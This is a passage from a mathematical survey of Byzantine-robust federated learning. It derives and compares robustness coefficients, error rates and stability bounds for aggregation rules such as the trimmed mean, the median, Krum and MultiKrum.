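$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\;S}\;\frac{\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2}.$$

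A rule is (f, κ)-robust exactly when κ ≥ κ\*, so every convergence theorem stated for κ also holds with κ\*. When all vectors in S are equal and the rule returns their common value, the ratio is 0/0. Bareilles and colleagues set this to −∞ so that it doesn't affect the supremum. If the rule returns any other value, the ratio counts as +∞, so κ\* can be finite only if the rule returns the common value whenever all vectors in S are equal.

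Under this definition, an upper bound on κ\* must hold for all possible vectors and every S, but a single configuration is enough to prove a lower bound, as with minimum diameter averaging above. The exact value is known only when the two bounds are equal. Allouah and colleagues called their coefficients tight, but showed this only up to constant factors. For Krum with n = 20 and f = 2, even the improved bounds show only that κ\* is between 1 and about 6.6.

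A smaller κ\* does not make a rule better in every respect. The supremum may come from a configuration that never arises in training, and Bareilles and colleagues acknowledge that goals other than closeness to the honest mean lead to other criteria. Resistance to the single-coordinate attack is one such goal.

### Methods outside these conditions

All of these conditions assume that the output depends only on the n received vectors and any random choices the rule makes. A server that scores workers against its own clean data uses additional information, so Ruan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis. They point out that clean data is often unavailable.

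The lower limit on κ does not bind a server that has clean data, because the server can use that data to distinguish cases that look identical from the messages alone. But if the data is unrepresentative, the server may reject an honest majority whose gradients all agree, which no rule with a finite κ can do.

In a data centre where one operator controls which data each machine processes, the operator can also assign the same data to several workers and use error-correcting codes to recover the right gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues note that this does not suit federated learning, in which participants keep their own data.

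Methods that score workers by their past behaviour also need a separate analysis, because the same n vectors can produce different outputs in different rounds. Worker momentum does not cause this problem, because the workers average over time and the server still applies an ordinary rule to n vectors. κ therefore bounds the error relative to the honest workers' mean momentum, but the analysis still needs a separate proof that this mean stays close to the honest gradient.

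## Computing the robustness coefficient of a rule

The robustness coefficient κ\* is the largest possible ratio of a rule's squared error to the honest variance, so the ratio for any one set of vectors is a lower bound on κ\*.

### What one data set shows

In the earlier example, the honest values are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the Byzantine value is 100. The median, 2, differs from the honest mean by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. The honest variance is 1.25, so the median's κ\* for n = 5 and f = 1 is at least 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

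The coefficient is much higher. The server cannot identify the honest workers, so the same five numbers could also have come from a Byzantine worker that sent 0 and an honest one that sent 100. The honest mean is then 26.5, the variance is about 1,801, and the ratio is 0.33. If the honest workers instead send −1, −1, 1 and 1 and the Byzantine worker sends 1, the median is 1, the honest mean is 0 and the variance is 1, which gives a ratio of 1. Trying more data sets can only raise the lower bound and cannot prove that the worst case has been found.

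### A limit for every rule

The example that limits λ, with n − f vectors at 0 and f at 1, also limits κ\*. A rule with a finite coefficient must again output 0. If the honest workers are the f that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0, then

- the honest mean is f/(n − f), so the squared error of the output 0 is f²/(n − f)²;
- the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

Dividing one by the other gives Allouah and colleagues' bound for all rules:

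$$\kappa^* \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

For n = 20 and f = 2, this lower bound is 0.125. For n = 5 and f = 1, it is 1/3, so no rule can guarantee a ratio as low as the 0.2 in the first example.

### The trimmed mean reaches the limit

It's enough to study the trimmed mean in one dimension. Squared error and variance are both sums over coordinates, so a bound that holds in every coordinate also holds for whole vectors.

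The proof needs one fact about averages. Let A be a subset that contains a fraction q of the honest values, and suppose its average lies t above the honest mean. The other honest values must then average tq/(1 − q) below the mean. Even with no spread inside either group, the honest variance is at least

$$q\,t^2 + (1-q)\Big(\frac{tq}{1-q}\Big)^2 = \frac{q}{1-q}\,t^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t^2 \le \frac{1-q}{q}\,\mathrm{Var}_S.$$

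Call this the subset inequality. By symmetry it also holds when A's average lies below the mean.

Now sort all n values as $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ and the honest ones as $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n-f)}$.

1. Deleting the f Byzantine values from the full list cannot lower the j-th smallest value, so $x_{(j)} \le s_{(j)}$. It moves each remaining value down by at most f places in the order, so $x_{(j)} \ge s_{(j-f)}$.
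2. The trimmed mean averages $x_{(f+1)}, \dots, x_{(n-f)}$. By step 1, it is at most the average of the n − 2f largest honest values and at least the average of the n − 2f smallest.
3. Both of these averages use a fraction q = (n − 2f)/(n − f) of the honest values. By the subset inequality, their squared distance from the honest mean is at most f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance.

The trimmed mean lies between the two averages, so its κ\* is at most f/(n − 2f). No rule can have a smaller κ\*, so the trimmed mean attains this bound exactly.

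Published comparisons use a larger figure. Allouah and colleagues prove

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{6f}{n-2f}\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big),$$

which is 0.84 for n = 20 and f = 2, and *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) repeats the formula. Their proof writes the error as a sum over the values on which the trimmed set and the honest set disagree. These are up to f Byzantine values that survive trimming and up to 2f honest values that do not. The proof then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to all 3f terms, as if every one of them could push the output in the same direction. But trimming removes values from both ends, so their effects partly cancel.

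Bareilles and colleagues pose the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median as open problems. The three steps above determine the coefficient of the trimmed mean, and the subset inequality also determines the coefficient of the median when n is odd.

### The median and the geometric median

Let n be odd and suppose the median lies above the honest mean. At least (n + 1)/2 of all values are at or above the median, and at least (n + 1)/2 − f of these are honest. Their average is no lower than the median, so the subset inequality gives

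$$\kappa^* \le \frac{n-1}{n-2f+1}.$$

Equality holds when (n − 1)/2 honest workers send 1 and all other workers send 0. For even n, the same argument gives κ\* ≤ n/(n − 2f), which is 1.25 for n = 20 and f = 2. Allouah and colleagues' published bound is about 5.1 for the same n and f.

As the share of Byzantine workers shrinks, the lower bound on the coefficient of any rule falls to zero, but the median's coefficient stays near 1. If honest workers are split almost evenly between two values, a single Byzantine worker can decide which value is the median, and both values are about one standard deviation from the honest mean.

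The geometric median has the same weakness, since in one dimension it is the median. For an upper bound in any dimension, let D be its distance from the honest mean. Moving from the honest mean to the geometric median raises the distance to an honest vector by at least D minus twice that vector's deviation from the mean. It lowers the distance to a Byzantine vector by at most D. The geometric median minimises the total distance, so the total cannot have risen, and

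$$(n-2f)\,D \le 2\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\| \le 2(n-f)\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_S}.$$

Squaring gives κ\* ≤ 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)².

### Krum and MultiKrum

The upper bound for Krum has a short proof, in which a vector's score is its average squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors:

1. An honest vector's score is at most its average squared distance to the honest vectors. Averaged over all honest vectors, that distance is $2\mathrm{Var}_S$, so the winner x has a score of at most $2\mathrm{Var}_S$.
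2. At least n − 2f of the winner's n − f nearest vectors are honest. For each such $x_j$ and any α > 0,
$$\|x-\bar x_S\|^2 \le (1+\alpha)\|x-x_j\|^2 + \Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)\|x_j-\bar x_S\|^2.$$
3. Averaging over these vectors gives
$$\kappa^* \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\Big(2(1+\alpha)+1+\frac1\alpha\Big).$$

Allouah and colleagues in effect take α = 1 in their proof, which makes the bracket 6 and the bound 6.75 for n = 20 and f = 2. Bareilles and colleagues choose the best value, α = 1/√2, which lowers the bracket to (√2 + 1)², about 5.83, and the bound to 6.56.

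The lower bound for Krum uses the same split that defeats the median. With n = 20 and f = 2, nine honest workers send 1, while the other nine honest workers and both Byzantine workers send 0. The vectors at 0 each score 7/18 and those at 1 each score 9/18, so Krum outputs 0. The honest mean is 1/2 and the honest variance is 1/4, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 1. In general, this construction gives a ratio of (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) for even n and (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) for odd n.

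Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m best-scoring vectors, but it had no proven coefficient until Bareilles and colleagues showed that

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \Big(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt m}+\frac fm\Big)^2\right\}.$$

For small m, this bound equals Krum's. With n = 20 and f = 2, it starts to fall at m = 8 and reaches its lowest value, 2.62, at m = n − f = 18.

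For the lower bound at m = n − f, let f honest workers send −1 and the other n − 2f honest workers send 0, while the Byzantine workers send a number just below 1. If n > 3f, the zeros have the lowest scores, and the Byzantine vectors have slightly lower scores than the honest −1s. MultiKrum therefore drops the honest −1s and outputs almost f/(n − f), while the honest mean is −f/(n − f). The error is twice as large as in the proof of the limit for all rules, with the same variance, so κ\* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f). For n = 20 and f = 2, this lower bound is 0.5.

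These two bounds leave open whether MultiKrum improves as Byzantine workers become rarer, because the lower bound tends to 0 and the upper bound to 1. The reason is visible if we write the upper bound at m = n − f as

$$\Big(1 + \big(\sqrt2+r\big)\sqrt{\tfrac{f}{n-2f}}\Big)^2, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac{f}{n-f}}.$$

The leading 1 bounds the contribution of the honest vectors that MultiKrum keeps. The deviations of all honest vectors from their mean sum to zero, so the sum over the kept vectors is the negative of the sum over the dropped ones. With m = n − f, MultiKrum drops at most f honest vectors, and by Cauchy-Schwarz their deviations contribute at most $r\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_S}$. So r can replace the 1, which lowers the bound from 2.62 to 0.90 for n = 20 and f = 2. When f/n is small, MultiKrum's κ\* lies between about 4f/n and 5.8f/n.

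### The multivariate Huber rule

The version of centered clipping that Gaucher and colleagues analyse sets its own radius. They call it a multivariate Huber estimator, because clipping steps of this kind perform gradient descent on Huber's penalty, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. Starting from a guess y, the server repeats the following:

1. Compute the distance from y to every received vector, and set τ to the 2f-th largest.
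2. Shorten every difference $x_i - y$ to length at most τ.
3. Add the sum of the shortened differences, divided by n − f, to y.

The f Byzantine vectors together can contribute a length of at most fτ. At least f of the 2f most distant vectors are honest, so fτ is no more than what remains of the honest vectors in that group after clipping. The error after one step is therefore at most the sum of the distances from y to the honest vectors in the group, divided by n − f. There are at most 2f of them, and Cauchy-Schwarz turns this into

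$$e_{t+1} \le \frac{2f}{n-f}\,(e_t + \mathrm{Var}_S),$$

where $e_t$ is the squared distance from y to the honest mean after t steps. If f < n/3, the factor is below 1 and the error settles at no more than 2f/(n − 3f) times the variance. For n = 20 and f = 2 that is 0.29.

The rule reaches this value only in the limit. After a fixed number of steps, part of the initial error $e_0$ remains, and it need not shrink when the honest vectors agree, so κ\* can be infinite. Starting from the coordinate-wise median keeps κ\* finite, because $e_0$ is then at most 1.25 times the honest variance for n = 20 and f = 2. Each step multiplies the remaining part of $e_0$ by 2/9, so three steps are enough for a coefficient of 0.30.

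### The bounds side by side

The last three columns are for n = 20 and f = 2. The "sharper" column gives the bounds derived above from the subset inequality and from the deviations that MultiKrum drops.

| Rule | Published upper bound on κ\* | Value | Sharper | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$ | 0.84 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Median | $4\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)^2$ | 5.06 | 1.25 | 1 |
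| Geometric median | $4\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)^2$ | 5.06 | – | 1 |
| Krum, 2023 | $6\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$ | 6.75 | – | 1 |
| Krum, 2026 | $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 6.56 | – | 1 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | $\big(1+(\sqrt2+r)\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}\big)^2$ | 2.62 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Multivariate Huber, in the limit | $\frac{2f}{n-3f}$ | 0.29 | – | 0.125 |

Gaucher and colleagues' tables attribute the trimmed-mean and Krum bounds to Allouah and colleagues but have 6f/(n − 2f) inside the brackets where the original has f/(n − 2f). For n = 20 and f = 2, the tables' version would give 1.31 for trimmed mean and 10.5 for Krum. The proofs in the original 2023 paper support the smaller values given by f/(n − 2f).

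### What a constant costs in tolerated faults

The trimmed mean's coefficient exactly matches the lower bound that holds for all rules. MultiKrum with m = n − f matches the bound up to a constant factor, as does the Huber rule when f/n is bounded away from 1/3. Krum, the median and the geometric median do not, because their coefficients stay near 1 or above no matter how small the fraction of Byzantine workers is.

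These constants matter because the convergence proof for robust gradient descent requires κB² < 1. If κ = c · f/(n − 2f), the requirement becomes

$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+cB^2}.$$

With c = 1, the trimmed mean tolerates as many Byzantine workers as any training algorithm can. For B = 1 and n = 20, that is six workers. MultiKrum's c is at least 4, so the proof can cover at most three. The Huber bound also allows three, because 2f/(n − 3f) < 1 means n > 5f. For Krum and both medians, the proof covers no Byzantine workers when B² ≥ 2, however many workers are honest.

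Loose bounds can reverse the ranking of two rules. Gaucher and colleagues say that the Huber rule has the tightest coefficient they know of, and that the trimmed mean needs n to exceed roughly 25f before κ falls below 1. Allouah and colleagues' formula puts the trimmed mean's threshold at 8.9f, and the exact coefficient puts it at 3f, which is better than the Huber rule's 5f.

### Bucketing

A server can also process the vectors before applying a rule. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* proposes bucketing, in which the server splits the n vectors at random into buckets of size s and applies the rule to the n/s bucket averages.

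Averaging s honest vectors reduces their variance by a factor of about s in expectation. If a rule's κ is constant, its expected squared error relative to the original variance also falls by a factor of about s. When s is of order n/f, the error therefore scales as f/n, which Krum and the medians do not achieve without this step. For vectors with d coordinates, the averaging takes about dn operations and leaves fewer inputs for the rule to process.

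Bucketing reduces the number of faults a rule can tolerate. One Byzantine vector can corrupt a whole bucket, so up to f of the n/s averages may be bad, and the Byzantine share rises by a factor of up to s. Allouah and colleagues give ⌊n/(2f)⌋ as the largest usable bucket size. For n = 20 and f = 2 this is 5, but that leaves four buckets, two of which may be corrupt, and no rule is robust when half of its inputs are bad, so the largest safe size in this case is 4.

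An unlucky grouping can also cancel the reduction in variance, for example by putting equal vectors in the same bucket. With the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 and buckets of two, the grouping (0, 3), (1, 2), (100) has averages 1.5, 1.5 and 100, whose median equals the honest mean. The grouping (0, 1), (2, 3), (100) has averages 0.5, 2.5 and 100. Their median is 2.5, twice as far from the honest mean as the median without bucketing.

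### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues' alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. It replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies the rule to the n averages. On the same five numbers, 0, 1, 2 and 3 all become 1.5, and 100 becomes 26.5. The median of these averages is 1.5, which is the mean of the honest values.

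If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

The proof compares each honest worker's mixed vector $y_i$ with the honest mean. Both are averages of n − f received vectors, and the two groups differ in at most f members. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the squared distance from $y_i$ to the honest mean is at most 4f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from $x_i$ to the honest vectors. Averaging this bound over all honest workers gives $\frac{8f}{n-f}\mathrm{Var}_S$, which bounds the variance of the mixed honest vectors plus the squared shift in their mean. The rule's squared error is at most κ times that variance, and combining this error with the shift gives the factor κ + 1.

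With 1,000 workers of which 10 are Byzantine, mixing lowers the proved bound for Krum from 5.9 to 0.56. The formula can be useless in small systems. For n = 20 and f = 2, it gives κ′ ≤ 0.89(κ + 1), which improves on κ only if κ exceeds 8, and no rule in the table has a bound that high. Gaucher and colleagues halve the factor to 4f/(n − f) with a different mixing step, in which the server simulates one round of a robust protocol designed for workers without a server. The smaller factor lowers the bound for Krum to 3.4 for n = 20 and f = 2.

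Mixing keeps all n inputs, so it tolerates any f < n/2 that the rule itself tolerates. However, finding the nearest vectors takes about dn² operations, which is the same order as Krum but more than the median (about dn) or the trimmed mean (about dn log n).

Allouah and colleagues tested both steps on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, based on the best accuracy reached during each run.

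| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

The median and the trimmed mean have the same result with bucketing because they become the same rule. Grouping seventeen vectors into buckets of two gives nine averages, and trimming four from each end leaves only the middle one, which is the median.

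The trimmed mean's gain, from 27% to 79%, cannot come from a better κ\*, because the trimmed mean alone already has the lowest value possible. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain the gain. Mixing evidently helped far more on the vectors in these runs than it does in the worst case.

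## Guarantees about unseen data

Minimising the honest loss fits the model to data that the honest workers already hold. A bound on that loss does not by itself limit the error on new data, because a model with enough parameters can memorise its training set and still predict badly.

Suppose honest worker i holds m data points, each an independent draw from a distribution $p_i$. The population loss is the expected loss on fresh data,

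$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_i}\,\ell(\theta,z),$$

and the honest loss estimates it from (n − f)m points. For a trained model $\hat\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat\theta)-\min R\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)-\min\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}\big].$$

The inequality holds because the lowest honest loss is on average no higher than the lowest population loss. (f, ε)-resilience bounds the last term. The other term on the right is the generalisation gap, which the earlier theorems do not bound.

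Two kinds of analysis give guarantees about unseen data. Statistical analyses directly bound the distance to θ\*, the minimiser of the population loss, and usually assume that all honest data come from one distribution. Stability analyses bound the generalisation gap and allow honest data to come from different distributions.

### One distribution for all honest workers

If every honest worker samples from the same distribution, their gradients differ only through sampling noise. When the gradient on one data point has total variance V², a worker's average over m points has variance V²/m. An (f, κ)-robust rule has an error of about $V\sqrt{\kappa/m}$, so the error floor approaches zero as workers collect more data.

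That estimate is for one fixed θ, but the workers reuse the same data in every round, so the parameters come to depend on the data. Byzantine workers can also steer training towards parameters where the sample is misleading. The proofs therefore bound the error at all θ simultaneously, which adds logarithmic factors.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, analyse a form of bucketing in which the k groups stay fixed and the server takes the geometric median of their averages. With k = 1 this is the plain mean, and with k = n it is the geometric median of all gradients. For a strongly convex population loss, about log(nm) rounds bring the distance to θ\* down to order

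$$C_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{kd}{nm}}, \qquad C_\alpha = \frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha},$$

where α lies between f/k and 1/2. The constant comes from a property of the geometric median: if all but a fraction α of the points lie within r of the truth, the geometric median lies within $C_\alpha r$ of it.

Each Byzantine worker can corrupt one group, so k must exceed 2f. Taking k proportional to f gives an error of order $\sqrt{df/(nm)}$, which is √f times the fault-free error. The smallest allowed k is not always the best. For n = 20 and f = 2, with α halfway between f/k and 1/2 as Chen and colleagues choose it, $C_\alpha\sqrt k$ is 24.6 with five groups and 13.7 with ten.

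Their theorem also holds when the set of f Byzantine workers changes from round to round. The impossibility result for switching workers does not apply because each honest worker uses all its data in every round.

### From √(f/n) to f/n

In terms of the faulty fraction, Chen and colleagues' error is of order $\sqrt{f/n}/\sqrt m$. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, improved the dependence to f/n. Leaving out the dimension and logarithms, they prove these rates for strongly convex population losses:

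$$\text{trimmed mean: } \frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}, \qquad \text{median: } \frac fn\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac1m.$$

The term $1/\sqrt{nm}$ is the ordinary sampling error of $nm$ data points. The median has an extra $1/m$ term because skewness separates a distribution's median from its mean. An average of $m$ samples is nearly normal, with skewness and standard deviation both of order $1/\sqrt m$, so its median differs from its mean by about $1/m$. Adding workers does not reduce this term, but it is no larger than the sampling error once $m$ is at least about $n$.

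The trimmed mean avoids that term but requires a stronger assumption, that gradients have exponentially light tails. It also needs an upper bound on f, which the median doesn't.

No algorithm can improve on the first two terms. To see where f/n comes from, take the problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A worker's m samples carry the same information about the mean as their average, which is normal with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt m$. Now consider two such distributions with slightly different means. If they overlap in all but a share f/(n − f) of their mass, Byzantine workers can supply the missing share in each case, and the server sees the same mixture either way. For n = 20 and f = 2 the share is 1/9, which allows the means to be $0.28\,\sigma/\sqrt m$ apart. Any estimate is therefore off by at least $0.14\,\sigma/\sqrt m$ in one of the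 two cases. (This argument makes each worker Byzantine with probability f/n, as Yin and colleagues also do for simplicity.)

The median attains exactly this limit in one dimension when there are many workers. If a tenth of them send huge values, the median moves to the 55.6th percentile of the honest values, which is 0.14 standard deviations above the mean. The bound from κ\* is much larger, at 1.1 standard deviations, because it must also cover honest workers split evenly between two distant values. Averages of many samples from one distribution do not split that way.

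The table puts numbers on the terms for one parameter and σ = 1, ignoring constants.

| n | f | m | $(f/n)/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt{nm}$ | 1/m | Chen and colleagues, $\sqrt{f/(nm)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 25 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.040 | 0.063 |

If the fraction of faulty workers stays the same, using fifty times as many workers does not change the error caused by the faults. Only more data per worker reduces it. With 20 workers, this error is smaller than the sampling error. In general, it dominates only when the number of faulty workers, f, exceeds √n, where n is the total number of workers.

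For quadratic losses, Yin and colleagues get the median's rate with one round of communication, in which each worker minimises its own loss and the server takes the median of the results. They also tested gradient descent on MNIST with 40 workers, two of which had every label y replaced by 9 − y. Logistic regression reached 88.0% test accuracy without faults. With faults, it reached 76.8% using the mean, 87.2% using the median and 86.9% using the trimmed mean. Label flipping is a mild attack, so these figures show little about the worst case.

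The theorem for the median has a condition that is easy to overlook. It requires

$$\frac fn+\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1+nm\hat LD)}{n-f}}+\frac{0.47\,S}{\sqrt m}<\frac12,$$

where $\hat L$ measures smoothness, D is the diameter of the parameter space and S bounds the skewness. With n = 20, f = 2, m = 10,000 and $\hat LD = 1$, the square root alone is 0.82 even for a single parameter, so the theorem does not cover this case. It would take about 100 workers for one parameter, and about 200 million for a million parameters.

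### Where the dimension enters

The noise V usually grows with the number of parameters. In a linear regression example, Yin and colleagues find that V is of order √d. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the resulting Byzantine term in gradient estimates, which is of order $(f/n)\sqrt{d/m}$ for the median. The available bound for the trimmed mean is larger by a factor of √d.

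Coordinate-wise rules have this drawback because an attacker can bias every coordinate at once. Suppose 900 honest workers send vectors with 100 independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and 100 Byzantine workers all send the vector (1, …, 1). In any one coordinate, the value 1 is unremarkable and the overall variance is still about 1. The median moves by 0.14 in each coordinate, so the vector of medians moves a Euclidean distance of 1.4.

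The attack is obvious along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates increase equally. In that direction, the Byzantine vectors are 10 units from the honest mean, and the variance is about 9.9 instead of 1. Coordinate-wise rules process each coordinate separately, so they don't measure either quantity.

Filtering, a method from high-dimensional robust statistics, does:

1. The server finds the direction in which the received vectors vary most.
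2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, it outputs the average.
3. Otherwise it removes or down-weights vectors that lie far out in that direction and starts again.

This works because Byzantine vectors cannot move the average without adding variance. If they make up a fraction α of the vectors and lie at distance D from the honest mean, they move the average by αD and add about αD² to the variance. Once the variance is of order σ² in every direction, D is at most about $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, so the average has moved by at most about $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$, regardless of the dimension.

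*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turns this into guarantees for training with strongly convex losses. It assumes only that the variance of a gradient is at most σ² in every direction. The table restates its rates in terms of n, f and m, without constants or logarithms.

| Rule | Error | Server operations per round |
|---|---|---|
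| Median or trimmed mean | $\sqrt{d(f+d)/(nm)}$ | nd |
| Filtering, standard threshold | $\sqrt{(f+d^2)/(nm)}$ | fnd³ |
| Filtering, lower threshold | $\sqrt{(f+d)/(nm)}$ | fnd³ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $\sqrt{(f+d)/(nm)}$ | – |

Under this assumption, f Byzantine workers reduce an optimal method's accuracy about as much as f extra parameters would. The error that faults add is again $\sqrt{f/n}/\sqrt m$ rather than $(f/n)/\sqrt m$, because bounding only the variance allows heavier tails than those of the normal distribution. Zhu and colleagues show that filtering with the standard threshold tolerates any Byzantine fraction below one half, but they have no such proof for the lower threshold.

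The robustness coefficient κ hides the same issue, as Gaucher and colleagues point out, because it compares a rule's error with the total variance over all directions. A stricter definition replaces the total by the largest variance in any single direction:

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \kappa\,\|\Sigma_S\|_{\mathrm{sp}},$$

where $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors in S and $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is its largest eigenvalue. Gaucher and colleagues put the possible gain in error at a factor of √d. In a small system it is much less. The n − f honest vectors vary in at most n − f − 1 directions, so with 18 honest workers and the same κ the gain cannot exceed √17, or about 4, however large the model.

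### The price in computation

For n = 20, f = 2 and d = 1,000, the table's operation counts are 20,000 for the median and 40 billion for filtering. Zhu and colleagues note that faster solvers can reduce filtering to about nd operations without losing accuracy. When n is smaller than d, a simpler option is for the server to find the direction of largest variance from the n² inner products between the vectors, which takes about n²d operations, the same order as Krum.

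*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) gives a randomised filter, RandEigen, that takes about nd operations, up to logarithmic factors, and keeps an error bound independent of d. RandEigen ran about 15 times faster than earlier filtering at d = 1,000. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server randomly projects the gradients into far fewer dimensions, computes a weight for each worker there, and applies the weights to the full gradients. This suits rules that weight whole vectors but not rules that treat each coordinate separately.

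### Honest workers with different distributions

Data from phones or hospitals rarely share one distribution. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, keep part of the assumption. In their model all honest workers share one way of turning inputs into features, and each has its own linear map from features to predictions. Workers fit the linear map themselves, and the server robustly aggregates only the gradients for the shared part. The squared gradient norm then has a finite-sample term of order

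$$\kappa\Big(\frac{d_{\mathrm{rep}}}{m(n-f)}+\frac{d_{\mathrm{head}}}{m}\Big)\sigma^2,$$

where $d_{\mathrm{rep}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ count the shared and personal parameters, σ² measures the noise in the labels and m is now the batch size. The term vanishes as m grows, and no constant G² remains. The proof needs the model to be correct for every honest worker, and it gives each worker fresh data in every round.

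Uniform stability requires no such model. It measures how much a trained model depends on any one data point. Let S and S′ be two honest datasets that differ in a single point, and let A(S) be the outcome of training on S, including whatever the Byzantine workers do in response. Training is β-uniformly stable if, for all such pairs,

$$\sup_z\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)\big]\le\beta.$$

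The generalisation gap is then at most β:

1. Pick a training point z and draw a fresh point z′ from the same worker's distribution. Let S′ be S with z replaced by z′.
2. The points z and z′ are interchangeable, so the expected loss of A(S) on its training point z equals the expected loss of A(S′) on z′.
3. The expected loss on fresh data minus the expected loss on this training point is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S),z')-\ell(A(S'),z')]$, which is at most β. Averaging over all training points gives the gap.

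An algorithm that is (f, ε)-resilient and β-uniformly stable thus has an expected population loss within ε + β of the minimum.

### Byzantine faults against poisoned data

For the honest loss, Byzantine workers and data poisoners force errors of the same order. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that the two differ in their effect on stability. They study smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which picks the n − f vectors whose largest directional variance is smallest and averages them. Suppose every loss is convex and L-smooth with gradients no longer than C, and training runs for T rounds with step size γ ≤ 1/L. Then

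$$\beta_{\text{Byzantine}}\le2\gamma C^2T\Big(\sqrt\kappa+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\Big), \qquad \beta_{\text{poisoning}}\le2\gamma C^2T\Big(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\Big).$$

The factor 2γC²T is the largest difference in loss between two runs whose updates never exceed length C, so the bracketed terms express instability as a fraction of that maximum. With n = 20, f = 2 and m = 1,000, the fault-free part is 1/18,000. Poisoning adds 0.11 to the bound, while Byzantine faults add at least 0.35, because √κ is at least that large. For strongly convex losses, Boudou and colleagues show that the instability stops growing with T.

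The proofs use different assumptions about faulty messages. Under poisoning, every message is a gradient of a well-behaved loss. The server may select different workers on S and S′, but the two selections share at least n − 2f workers, and a gradient step on the shared workers' convex losses does not increase the distance between the two runs. Only the remaining workers, at most f in each selection, can increase it. Byzantine messages need not resemble gradients, so the proof must compare each run with the honest average and count the aggregation rule's error twice, once for each run.

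The matching lower bound for Byzantine faults uses a single parameter θ and the loss zθ, whose gradient is z everywhere. For example, with n = 15 workers, of which f = 5 are Byzantine, five honest workers hold only the value C and the other five hold only −C, so the variance of the honest workers' gradients is C².

- On the original data, the Byzantine workers send 2C. These five vectors together with the five at C have variance C²/4, the smallest of any ten. SMEA averages them and gets 1.5C, more than any honest gradient.
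- If one data point changes from C to 0, one honest gradient becomes slightly smaller than C. The Byzantine workers notice and send an enormous number instead. SMEA discards them and returns the honest average, which is almost 0.

A single data point therefore determines whether the model moves by 1.5γC per round or hardly at all. Poisoners cannot carry out this attack, because they fix their data before training starts and their gradients never exceed C. They can still exploit near-ties in SMEA's selection, so that changing one point replaces up to f of the selected workers. The term f/(n − f) is therefore unavoidable for SMEA too.

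The construction works for f ≥ n/3 and gives a Byzantine term of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. For f < n/3, such as two Byzantine workers in 20, Boudou and colleagues prove only the upper bound, and it is not known whether the two kinds of fault differ there by more than a constant.

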